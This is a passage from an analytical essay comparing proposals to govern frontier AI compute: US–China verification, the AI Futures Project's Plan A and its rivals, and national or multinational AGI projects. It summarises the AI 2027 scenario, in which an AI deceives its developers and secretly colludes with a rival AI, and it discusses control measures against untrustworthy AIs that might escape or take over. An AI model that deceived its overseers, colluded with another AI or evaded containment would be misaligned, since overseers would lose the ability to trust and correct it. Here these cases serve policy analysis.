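Companies will probably object mainly that inspection would expose their models, code and customer data. In Cankaya's design, this information never leaves the data center, and outsiders receive only hashes and brief verdicts. Even a deliberate fault in an American device could reveal only one bit of information, and the two sides would agree on how many faults to tolerate.

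But some American computers in China would have to process complete Chinese models, and a leak that would be harmless elsewhere could be serious there. The isolated computers might fill only three server racks, so guards could protect them more closely than a whole data center. Every additional site would need its own set, though, and each set adds a possible point of failure. A few shared sites would be easier to guard, but the secrets would have to be sent to them.

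Inspection adds little to the risk of theft if a rival's spies can already take a company's models, but if security improves enough to keep spies out, the inspection equipment could become the weakest point.

Customers face a different risk, because the two governments could agree to search people's exchanges with AI for purposes other than verification. The owner has to keep the recorded traffic, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as the agreement requires. Inspectors can later search it with new software, which makes cheating harder because a cheat can't know what that software will detect. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action, but neither safeguard would protect customers if both governments wanted to read the records.

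## Raising a shared limit under a US–China agreement

Under Plan A, companies keep training AI, but only up to a limit on capabilities that the United States and China raise together. The AI Futures Project proposed this plan after publishing a forecast, *AI 2027*, in which one American company ends up with half of the world's AI compute and the two governments make a deal only after they have built systems far smarter than people.

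### From forecast to recommendation

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, centers on two fictional developers, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In the story, China concentrates its compute first. By mid-2026, DeepCent leads a national research effort that uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80 percent of the country's new chips go to a single guarded site at a nuclear power plant.

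The story splits into two endings in late 2027, when researchers find signs that OpenBrain's best system is deceiving them. In one, the company keeps using the system and humanity dies out. In the other, the slowdown ending, the US president uses emergency powers over industry to stop the trailing American companies' projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent, and the company uses its lead to replace the suspect system with ones people can understand better.

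The US and China then reach an agreement in mid-2028. Both sides promise to deploy AI systems built to keep the peace, and they plan to replace their existing chips with tamper-evident ones that would enforce the treaty. But the chips aren't ready, and China's misaligned system secretly makes a deal with the American one during the talks. Verification therefore has almost no effect on the outcome. The transfer of compute to OpenBrain is the measure that matters, which makes this ending an early version of Plan B.

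*AI 2027* presents both endings as forecasts and says it does not endorse many of the actions in either. The slowdown ending is a best guess at how people might muddle through, given optimistic assumptions about alignment. It leaves a small committee in charge of the world's most powerful technology. 80,000 Hours describes the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

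*AI 2040: Plan A* recommends what people should do instead. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its authors believe that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare. The new scenario mixes advice with prediction. The authors chose to have the American government make good decisions, but they have other countries act as they expect those countries would, including trying to thwart the United States when that serves them. They forecast economic growth, the pace of AI progress and China's reactions on the assumption that the United States makes decisions they don't expect it to make. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes Kokotajlo as saying that it is still good to recommend the right actions, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

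### The first agreement and the temporary halt

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal begins with each country declaring its compute. The whole world then pauses new training runs, probably with inspectors checking only that data centers are used solely for inference. The two governments can enforce this pause while engineers finish work on the harder checks.

The halt lasts about a year. By 2030 the two countries have moved nearly all their chips into whitesites and have the equipment to monitor them. The governments stop only about a year before 2031, when superintelligence arrives in the paper's scenario of an unrestrained race.

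Training resumes in the early 2030s. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten, existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build the models and sell access to them, but only in monitored data centers and up to the shared ceiling. People everywhere can use the models. Other governments join as something between observers and voters. They follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

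### Publishing research to decide what to ban

The two governments need some way to learn what a new training method might do before they permit it. The proposed solution is total research transparency, under which companies at the frontier must publish their algorithms and let outsiders examine their models, though they keep the parameters private. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls this the main mechanism for deciding what the regulations should be.

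In an example the scenario sets in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job. This would be worth a lot of money but would undermine safety testing, because inspectors examine a model before release and this one would keep changing afterwards. The company has to publish the result, so researchers around the world notice it. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to ban the method if the United States does the same.

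Publication is also meant to discourage this kind of research, because a company that must share its discoveries with competitors has less reason to fund the work. Critics in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread doubted that this would work, because the first company to use a method still has a head start and many researchers prefer to work where they can publish. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, accepted much of this on a podcast. He said that transparency alone isn't enough and that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulators.

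The parameters stay private because anyone who can download a model can strip its safeguards, and because a secret project could build on it. On the scenario's default path, an AI that outperforms the top human experts appears only two months before superintelligence, so a secret project that obtained such a model would have little work left.

### Growth through chips

Under Plan A, the governments try to get most of the progress below the ceiling from larger training runs and as little as possible from better algorithms, so the chip stock grows very fast. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The American limit in 2032 is 5 billion, or 25 times as many. To reach it, the stock would have to double every eight to ten months, even before counting other countries' chips. Chip sales have lately doubled about every nine months, so a limit this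 high hardly slows the buildup.

Progress can still slow while the compute limit rises, if algorithms improve more slowly. A limit that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year. For its training cap, MIRI estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, the combined effect is equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute each year, or 2.9 doublings. With algorithms frozen, only 1.3 doublings a year would remain. No regulator could freeze algorithms completely, and the authors accept that alignment research itself will produce some improvements.

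The compute limits are tradable, so a holder that doesn't need its whole allowance can sell the rest. Trading moves chips to whoever values them most and leaves the agreed total unchanged. But the limits are also supposed to keep the two rivals in balance, and a large sale from one to the other would upset that balance. The governments would therefore need to monitor the trades as well as the totals.

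Compute is the central control in the plan, even though the plan allows so much of it, because governments can destroy chips as well as monitor them. A country that regrets a large increase in compute can still switch it off, but it can't undo the discovery of a better algorithm. For this reason, the plan would put new data centers where the rival could seize them unless the owner destroyed them first, an arrangement called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Relying on chips also handicaps anyone who cheats. If ability depends mainly on scale, a secret project with few chips falls further behind as the open projects grow.

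The argument depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. In the LessWrong discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan's forecasts replied that it has been rare for an architecture to suddenly work with far less compute than the frontier uses, and saw no reason Plan A would make this more common. That is a fair reading of the record so far, but publishing every algorithm makes such a discovery more dangerous, because the parties couldn't keep it from anyone.

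Thomas Larsen, another co-author, thinks the buildup makes sense only if rapid scaling has large benefits (for instance, because secret projects are a real threat), verification is reliable, and the data centers can be reliably destroyed. If any of these conditions fails, he thinks governments should build less. More data centers do more harm when regulation fails, and they speed up the race if the deal collapses and the chips survive. Nobody has tested the verification or destruction systems at scale.

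Even during the "slowdown," the scenario's economy roughly doubles every year, according to 80,000 Hours, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans have paid work. Everyone else lives on a public dividend tied to compute. Alexander reports that the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for the collapse in prices. A government whose citizens live on income from data centers would find it hard to shut those centers down, which weakens the claim that growth through chips is easy to reverse.

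### The pause at expert level and the last step

In the mid-2030s, the two governments stop raising the shared limit on AI capability when it reaches about the level of the best human experts. They plan to hold it there for around five years while enormous numbers of AIs at that level do research on alignment and other problems. In an unrestrained race, developers would pass through this stage in two months.

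The plan's safety argument rests on what AI researchers call control, meaning precautions that work even if these systems are untrustworthy and try to escape or do harm. The data centers that let inspectors check compute also keep the AI in. Their outside connections are so slow that copying a model's parameters through them would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and report anything suspicious to human monitors, who can also read the models' written reasoning. Companies have less reason to cut corners on these precautions because they are no longer racing.

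One reader doubted that millions of human-level AI systems could work for years without taking over. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that the schedule assumes control works on AIs as capable as top experts, and that the AIs doing the research solve alignment within a couple of years. If control fails before that level, governments should pause at a lower one, and if alignment takes longer, the pause has to last longer. These adjustments are sensible, but both make the plan more dependent on the deal surviving. Weaker AIs would presumably take longer to solve alignment, and a longer pause gives the deal more time to break down.

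The authors expect new inventions to help somewhat. In their scenario, reliable lie detectors appear in 2037, after which a leader who refuses a test looks guilty. They think there is about a two-in-three chance that such detectors would exist at that stage. They say the detectors are an illustration and that the rest of the plan doesn't rely on them.

The last step comes in 2040. Once people are very confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments hand them control of nuclear weapons and similar powers, while elected leaders keep making ordinary policy. Superintelligence comes soon after. Alexander says it follows so quickly partly for the sake of the story. In his view, most of the dangers of waiting are gone after the handover, and if the systems asked to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should agree. He adds that the authors regard the timetable as provisional and would recommend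 going slower or faster if the evidence changed.

### The authors' odds

The authors estimate a roughly 15 percent chance of catastrophe even if governments adopt something like Plan A. They put the odds of adoption at 5 to 20 percent, which implies a 4 to 17 percent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

Their main worry is that a harmful AI design will pass every safeguard. Compute controls can do little to prevent this, because even if inspectors accounted for every chip and verified every training run, the two governments could still approve a system that deceives them.

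The deal may also not last. One author puts the risk that it dissolves or loses most of its effect within five years at 35 to 40 percent, with wide error bars. The plan needs about ten years, and if the risk stayed the same in the second five, the chance of a working deal at the end would be only 36 to 42 percent. He thinks better AI will probably produce technologies that stabilize the agreement, such as improved verification, which would make the later years safer. A breakdown also wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe, particularly after several years of successful alignment research. Still, much of the plan's safety depends on what people achieve early.

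### Measures that don't need China

Since the full deal is unlikely to happen soon, Kokotajlo has proposed measures that one government could take alone, starting with domestic regulation. They include the 80/20 split of a company's compute between customers and research.

OpenAI devoted about half of its compute to research in 2025. The split would cut its research compute by 60 percent, from about 850,000 to 340,000 H100-equivalents. But if OpenAI's total compute doubled every nine months, its research compute would return to the old level within a year. At that growth rate, the split would therefore cause a one-time delay of about a year. It would not slow research further unless the government also tightened the ratio or limited total compute.

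A limit on research compute is attractive as a first step because it hurts companies less than a halt. They lose research capacity but keep serving customers, with more compute available for that. A regulator would have to define research carefully. A rule that limited only training would miss much of what it was meant to restrict, because companies also use inference to generate training data with finished models and to run AI agents that do their own experiments. It would be better to classify work by whether a paying outsider asked for it.

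The scenario's list of early policies includes limiting the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, supports this idea because it would stop a few employees from having far better AI than everyone else. It would also let the public and the government see how capable the newest systems are.

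Domestic rules like these need no foreign inspectors, so a government could introduce them long before the verification equipment is ready. They would also give regulators practice at measuring how companies use their chips. But they slow only the country that adopts them, so a government afraid of losing its lead will keep them mild.

### Stopping altogether

Plan S, the shutdown, is the main rival to Plan A among people who agree that a deal is necessary. Plan A takes it seriously. In the version of Plan S it likes best, the world stops for at least three to five years to think and plan, then resumes much more slowly than under Plan A. Others want the halt to last more than 25 years.

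A shutdown is simpler to run, because inspection is easier and officials don't have to decide every few months whether the next increase is safe. Under Plan A, regulators in many countries have to make that decision correctly for years, across dozens of companies, with systems close to the dangerous level. Wrongly approving a single model could lead to disaster. A clear ban on new training is also easier for the public to understand and for governments to defend.

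The authors prefer Plan A mainly because they expect any deal to break down. If the deal fails after three years, Plan A will have produced three years of alignment research by increasingly capable AI, while Plan S will have produced little beyond the delay. They say readers should favor Plan S if they think the deal is stable and that more capable AI would either not help much with safety or be too dangerous to use.

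Supporters of Plan S dispute the value of that research. They argue that current AI systems aren't good at the kind of thinking alignment most needs, and that building systems closer to the dangerous level makes a breakdown of the agreement worse. The second point is strong, because if Plan A collapses in its fourth year, both countries will have better models and far more chips than when they started. The alignment work done by then would have to make up for a much shorter race.

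One commenter in the AI Futures Project's thread pointed out that if chip factories keep expanding and chip research continues during a shutdown, the race will restart with much more compute. If annual chip output doubled every nine months, it would grow sixteenfold during a three-year shutdown. The commenter would therefore reduce the number of chips and factories and ban research on more efficient chips.

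### Restricting or dismantling the chip supply

Two other proposals in the thread make the supply of chips the main control. In one, called Plan A*, governments would heavily restrict the supply of compute but let algorithms improve. Its proposer, who had worked on the scenario for months, estimated that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the published plan's authors replied that Plan A* was among about five plans that could compete with the published version.

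Another commenter made the best case for it by imagining how regulators would try to slow algorithmic progress in practice. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics notice that its model seems smarter, although the standard tests don't show it. The American regulator has 200 employees and is also handling complaints about bias, persuasion and alleged harm to fish from a data center in the ocean. By the time it contacts India, several other companies have copied the method. Months later, the president has to decide whether to confront other world leaders over a slight rise in a technical measure of deception. The commenter doubted that regulators could slow progress more than twofold this way, and was much more confident that they could control factories and machines.

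This is a convincing account of how such an agency might work, and controls on factories would avoid most of the problem. But Plan A* gives up the advantage the authors see in growth through chips, because improvements in algorithms can't be reversed. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. For the plan to provide 15 to 30 years, the chip shortage would have to slow algorithmic research drastically by leaving researchers too little compute for experiments. That might happen, since many methods prove useful only at large scale, but nobody has measured how strong the effect would be.

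The commenter who told the story about India proposed going further and dismantling the supply chain. Governments would destroy many of the existing AI chips, the advanced factories, the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and the equipment for making them, and would disperse the teams that know how to build these things. The commenter guessed that rebuilding it all and training frontier AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

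China's recent experience somewhat supports the lower figure. Another participant cited press reports that China had worked on its own extreme ultraviolet machine since around 2019, completed a prototype in 2025 with the help of former ASML engineers, and hoped to make working chips with it by 2028. On that schedule, the project would take a determined state with access to parts and experienced people about nine years. A country that had recently dismantled its industry might be quicker, because its engineers would still remember their work.

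The great advantage of dismantling the factories is that the delay would continue after the agreement ended. If Plan A or Plan S collapses, companies can start training again almost immediately. Without factories, they would first have to rebuild the industry, which would give governments years to negotiate again.

One of Plan A's authors called the idea plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 chips, which would hardly matter next to a legal stock of billions, might be the most powerful project anywhere if there were no other AI chips. It would also have many years to improve its algorithms. The proposer thought spies would probably discover such a project, and that its chips would mostly wear out after about five years. The United States and China would also have shown that they were prepared to bomb someone else's factories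 by destroying their own.

The economic cost would be high. The proposer argued that the stock market crash would be at most about twice as bad as the one Plan A would cause, since Plan A also begins by stopping all training. Another participant thought the difference would be larger, because investors under Plan A could hope that growth would soon resume. People could also lose access to new phones and computers, depending on how many factories governments closed.

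| Proposal | Training | Chip supply | Time its supporters expect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Resumes under a rising ceiling | Grows very fast | About 10 years | Regulators approve a dangerous system, or the race restarts with many more chips |
| Plan S | Stops | Could keep growing | At least 3 to 5 years, or more than 25 | The deal collapses with little progress on alignment |
| Plan A* | Continues slowly | Heavily restricted | 15 to 30 years | Algorithms improve anyway, and nobody can reverse that |
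| Dismantling | Stops | Destroyed | 10 to 20 years after a collapse | A small secret project gains a large advantage |

### A deal without a way to settle disputes

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* accepts much of the AI Futures Project's aim but criticizes the agreement. It argues that Plan A describes in detail how the two countries would watch each other and how each could destroy the other's compute, but says almost nothing about how they would decide what to allow. In the continual learning example, two presidents decide by threatening each other over the phone. The scenario's general rule is that countries ban whatever a majority, weighted by bargaining power, considers unsafe.

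The critic says that international agreements normally exist to replace this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for disputes so that the stronger country doesn't just get its way. Governments would need something similar before they gave a rival the power to cripple their economy. Such a procedure may be hard to set up, because if only the United States and China vote, nobody can break a tie, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote. The critic also couldn't tell whether the wise decisions in the scenario were a forecast or just a hope.

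A co-author of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that transparency and the threat of mutual destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to work out each dispute as it arose. The critic answered that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing, because they would be exchanging a vague danger from AI for a definite danger from their main rival. The threat of destruction is also harder to use well than its nuclear counterpart, because radar can detect missiles in the air, while experts would disagree about whether an advance in AI was dangerous.

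The reply shows why someone might prefer Plan A to an unrestrained race, but it doesn't address the critic's point about adoption. The draft by Scher and colleagues handles disagreement better, because medium-sized training runs need the written consent of both superpowers and don't go ahead without it. Under Plan A, companies may generally use a new method until governments agree to ban it, so the risky work continues while governments disagree.

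Plan A could borrow the stricter rule and require both countries to consent to every increase in the ceiling and every major new method. This would settle who decides, but it would also let either government block progress for as long as it liked. A country content with the existing models might never agree to another increase. Plan A would then turn into Plan S without anyone having chosen it, but with the much larger stock of chips that Plan A allowed.

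## Concentrating and securing compute in a national or multinational project

Plan A leaves the chips with many owners and has two rival governments watch them. Other plans gather the chips in one project that builds the most advanced AI and keeps everyone else from doing so. The American version is meant to build superintelligence before China does. In the multinational version, called MAGIC, countries share one laboratory and forbid anyone outside it to train large models. Supporters of both versions expect one project to be easier to guard than many companies, and to have time for safety work because nobody would be close behind.

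### Aschenbrenner's clusters

Aschenbrenner (2024) made the best-known case for the American version in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would start some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. He also expected AI companies to join more or less voluntarily, much as Boeing and Lockheed work for the Pentagon, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars.

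He estimated the size of the largest training clusters by assuming that they would grow tenfold every two years.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Billions of dollars |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | Tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | Over $1 trillion |

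His figures for 2026 have held up well, since the New Carlisle site comes close to them in chips, power and cost. His later figures are much larger. The 2028 cluster would hold half as many chips as the world had in May 2026, and the 2030 cluster would use more than a fifth of the electricity that the United States generated when he wrote.

Aschenbrenner wants these clusters in the United States. Power shortages were already pushing companies abroad, and IFP mentions a five-gigawatt campus that an American-owned firm proposed in Brazil. He worries most about Middle Eastern autocracies, where the host government could steal a model's parameters or seize the chips. He thinks American natural gas could power even the largest cluster if the government relaxed environmental and permitting rules.

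The project is also supposed to help with safety. Aschenbrenner considers alignment solvable but thinks things could easily go wrong once AI systems speed up AI research. The project could use part of a one- or two-year lead to work on alignment, but a lead of a month or two would leave almost no time to slow down.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI hardware its highest priority rating, which would put the project's orders ahead of other customers'.

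As of October 2026, there is no public sign that Congress has created such a program, and private companies still train the leading American models. The closest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It brings together the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data, but its stated aim is to speed up scientific research, so it doesn't do what the Commission asked for.

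### Finding the chips and the power

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI spent a year studying how a national project could work. They interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and data center builders. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes most of them anonymously and blacks out many details, so outsiders can't check some of its most alarming findings.

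They think a project could install three to five gigawatts of gas turbines at one site fairly quickly if the government waived environmental rules, enough to power about 2 million H100s. At 40 percent utilization, such a site could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, roughly twelve times the estimate for Grok 4's training run. The Department of Energy had told them that nobody could supply more than one gigawatt at one site within the next couple of years, but they suspect the officials were considering only low-carbon sources.

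Gas turbines were sold out, and a new gas plant takes five to seven years to build. Harris and Harris were told that the build time could fall to just over two years without permitting and supply problems. Anthropic has asked the government for loans to domestic manufacturers of turbines and grid equipment, and for reserves of these products.

Chips may be less of a problem for a first cluster of this size. Harris and Harris estimate that TSMC's Arizona factory could make the logic dies for 11.5 million H100s a year if it made nothing else, so 2 million would take about two months. But nearly all of TSMC's packaging was in Taiwan, so TSMC would have to send the dies there to be packaged. Intel could package about 3.6 million H100s a year, much of that in North America, so it might finish the order in under seven months if it served no other customers. The project would still need memory from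 South Korea.

A government in a hurry could also take over chips that companies already own. Harris and Harris think the United States probably has enough of these chips to train a superintelligence if one is possible within about two years. But they consider the buildings that house the chips far too easy to attack.

### Protecting the site and the model

In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data center with former special forces soldiers. One soldier thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of a $2 billion site. The site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Fixing the vulnerability beforehand would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. The estimate comes from a single visit, but the fix would be worth making at that price even if the soldier was only partly right.

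The supply chain is much harder to fix. Transformers, generators and other electrical equipment often contain Chinese parts, and some parts have no supplier outside China. A Chinese manufacturer could sabotage this equipment or deliver it late. Harris and Harris also point to the small controller chips that monitor temperature and power on a server. These chips keep running when the server is off and have privileged access to its hardware. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of them. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that only full control of the supply chain, from mining to installation, would guarantee security. Moving production to the United States or its allies would take years.

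The project would also have to stop spies from copying the model. RAND's widely cited security scale has five levels. The fifth is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states, and Harris and Harris think superintelligence would need it. One expert told them that even the fourth level would take a year and a half to two years to reach. The fifth would almost certainly require new buildings, partly because servers leak electromagnetic signals that spies can pick up unless the servers stand well away from the walls.

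Security measures would also restrict who could work on the project. A senior researcher interviewed by Harris and Harris said that well over half of the researchers at the leading American labs were born abroad. Strict vetting might therefore exclude many of the best people, and constant monitoring would slow down the rest.

### Keeping everyone else out

Securing a project's compute does not stop others from competing with it. To limit domestic competition, the US government could use the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to direct the supply of goods needed for national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the government might use the act to take so much of the country's compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would have much the same effect as nationalizing the companies. Lawyers disagree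 about whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

The main tool abroad is export controls. Harris and Harris consider the existing controls too narrow because Chinese companies keep evading them, for example by setting up new subsidiaries that aren't on the list of banned buyers. They would instead let chipmakers and their suppliers sell only to approved customers. This would close the subsidiary loophole, but chip companies would lose much of the Chinese market.

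From the project's first day, American agencies would actively delay Chinese AI projects in addition to denying China chips. Most of the methods are blacked out in the published text.

### Deciding when to stop

A project that gathers compute to win a race needs a way to tell when it should stop. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features in case the United States centralizes AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should.

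| Feature | Purpose | Triggered by compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting to leaders | Warn of dangerous abilities early | Partly |
| Pause protocols | Halt work when risk passes a threshold | No |
| Board with legal authority | Approve or block new models | No |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint | No |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and prepare for crises | No |
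| Verification project | Develop ways to check a future agreement | No |
| Plan for automated research | Limit what AI researchers may do unsupervised | No |

Technical staff would report every quarter, and also whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list or "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. The companies' own safety policies use factors of two (OpenAI), four (Anthropic) and six (Google DeepMind) for testing.

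If chips and algorithms together raised effective compute 7.5-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation for Plan A, the project would reach these factors about every four, eight and eleven months. The quarterly reports would come more often than that, so the compute trigger would matter mainly in unusual periods, such as when a huge new cluster started up or AI systems began to improve algorithms much faster. These are probably the most dangerous periods, so the extra trigger is worth having.

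After any of these reports, the project would stop only if the board blocked the next training run or if staff or leaders called an emergency pause. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants Congress to give the board binding power. Harris and Harris would also allow a halt after a serious security breach, evidence that a superintelligence would be too hard to control, or signs that oversight was failing.

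The leaders of a national project would find it hard to use these powers, because they would probably have to stop when they believed they were closest to winning, without knowing for certain how far behind China was. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants the project to keep the option of abandoning the race and turning to diplomacy. The verification work would help, because a country that wants to stop needs a way to check that its rival has stopped too.

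### MAGIC and the exempt laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes letting only one laboratory in the world develop advanced AI. Member countries would ban all other training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require cloud companies to refuse them. Over time, they would also track chips and deny them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which took roughly twenty times the compute allowed to everyone else. Its researchers would try to build versions that people could understand and prove safe, and would move on to slightly more capable models only after succeeding. If they couldn't prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Unlike an American project, where someone has to make the case for stopping, MAGIC would require its researchers to make the case for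 continuing.

The laboratory would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore, and would have no internet connection. Researchers would work in separate groups and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Many countries could join the ban, but only vetted people would do the research. In return for joining, countries would share in the results, starting with narrow scientific tools for problems such as drug discovery.

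In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) add a lower threshold above which companies would have to show that a model was safe before training it. They also want a "kill switch", a procedure for ordering developers and cloud companies to halt a training run or withdraw a model. Governments would practice it every few months, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. One country would introduce these rules first and then draft a treaty. Miotti and Wasil hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but no country has signed such a treaty.

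In Aschenbrenner's project, the United States would also form something like a wartime alliance. It would share the work with other democracies, as it did with Britain on the atomic bomb, and later offer benefits to countries that accepted limits on their own AI. The main difference from MAGIC is that the allies would try to beat China instead of including it.

| | American project | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
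| Who trains frontier models | The US government and its contractors, perhaps with allies | One international laboratory |
| How it excludes others | Priority for chips at home, export controls and sabotage abroad | A worldwide cap, backed by export controls |
| Who sets the pace | China's progress | The laboratory's safety research |
| What it needs first | A secure site and a lead | A treaty that includes the United States and China |

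MAGIC depends entirely on the cap, because without it the laboratory would be just one more competitor. MAGIC's own research could also weaken the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the safer designs to get the same abilities from smaller models, and if those methods leaked, a company could build a far more powerful model without exceeding 10^24 FLOP. They therefore propose vetting all research before sharing it, even with member countries, and lowering the cap over time.

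Hausenloy and colleagues leave out the hardest parts of their plan. They acknowledge that they don't discuss whether a worldwide ban is politically possible. They also don't explain how to prove that a model is safe or which countries would decide whether a proof was good enough. A laboratory that needs such a proof to proceed could wait decades, and members might lose patience long before then.

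### Does concentration bring security and time?

Moving chips into one project gives it a one-time boost. The forced sale in AI 2027, for example, gives one company 2.5 times its former share of the world's compute. If effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year anyway, that equals about five and a half months of progress. China could do the same with its own chips, and Harris and Harris think its government is better at concentrating hardware than the American government. If both countries did it, the relative gain might be small.

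A new site takes well over a year to build, and the expert estimated that reaching the fourth level of security would take a year and a half to two years. If the American lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a project that stopped work until its site was ready would lose that lead, because the wait would be three or four times as long. If the project kept working in existing data centers, spies could copy what it built there.

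Harris and Harris answer that they believe Chinese intelligence has already penetrated all the leading American labs, so the United States has no lead to lose until it secures them. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and the public cannot know whether he was right. If the secrets have already leaked, any remaining American lead must come mostly from chips. The head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek has said that export controls on chips are the main limit on China's progress.

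A lead in chips would keep some of its value even if China stole a finished model. The theft would immediately erase the advantage in training, but the side with more chips could still run more copies of the model or let each copy work longer. This is a reason to keep expanding inference capacity even if security fails.

The time for safety work would therefore come mainly from slowing other developers, and much less from putting the chips in one place. Harris and Harris rely on export controls and on delaying Chinese projects, and MAGIC relies on its cap. Once the new site exists, concentration reduces the number of buildings and people to guard. But a government could get most of the security benefit by imposing strict security on existing companies, and Harris and Harris recommend many such steps even without a national project.

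### Would it provoke a race?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the case for a national project is self-defeating. The case rests on the assumptions that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. But China would then understand it too, and could go to war rather than let the United States build superintelligence first. Racing would also leave less time to make the AI controllable. If the United States won and kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it could use it to escape democratic limits.

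They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which both prefer that nobody races and each races only because it fears the other will. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The remedy for a trust dilemma is credible evidence that the other side is holding back.

Harris and Harris reply that the race has already begun. They argue that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke China just as a government project would, and they expect China to steal the company's model and sabotage its data centers near the end of the race. They report that no national security professional they interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously.

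Their first point is convincing as a criticism of leaving everything to companies, but it doesn't show that a national project is safer. Unlike a company, the project would have intelligence agencies attacking Chinese laboratories on its behalf from the start. Everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that the project's enormous use of power would reveal it, so China would have time to respond. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Against Aschenbrenner*, faults Aschenbrenner for failing to consider a pause properly and for being too pessimistic about international cooperation.

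The two sides are closer on verification than they seem. Harris and Harris would consider an agreement that didn't depend on trust, and they want the project to help develop the technology to verify it. They think that technology is years away, so they would race in the meantime. If engineers could check data centers sooner, much of the Harrises' argument against cooperation would no longer hold.

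An article in Lawfare argued that desperate measures to win by 2027 make no sense if AGI is a decade away, because researchers and diplomats could use those years to make it safer. Harris and Harris answer that the power plants and chips would be useful anyway, since there is plenty of demand for running today's AI. They are right about the infrastructure, but the United States couldn't undo a campaign of sabotage against China.

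### Who would control the project?

Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to restrain the project. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him as saying that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years". Harris and Harris also support a national project, but they think these checks would fail when faced with superintelligence. A political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history, and secrecy would leave very few people able to object.

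Harris and Harris suggest learning from the nuclear chain of command, which lets base commanders decide on a launch in some situations, subject to extra checks. The project would have to settle in advance which decisions its operators could make quickly and which had to go to someone answerable to voters. Inspectors would talk to the researchers directly instead of hearing only from managers. Unlike a nuclear weapon, however, a superintelligence could help its operators deceive the people overseeing them, and Harris and Harris admit that nobody has experience designing oversight for something like that.

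They also argue that the alternative is worse, because Xi Jinping alone would control a superintelligence built in China. That is a reason to prefer American control to Chinese control, but not to prefer a national project to several competing companies under regulation, where no single group would have the most powerful system to itself. MAGIC would spread control among countries, but its members would still depend on a small group of researchers whose work most members weren't allowed to see.

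### One site, one target

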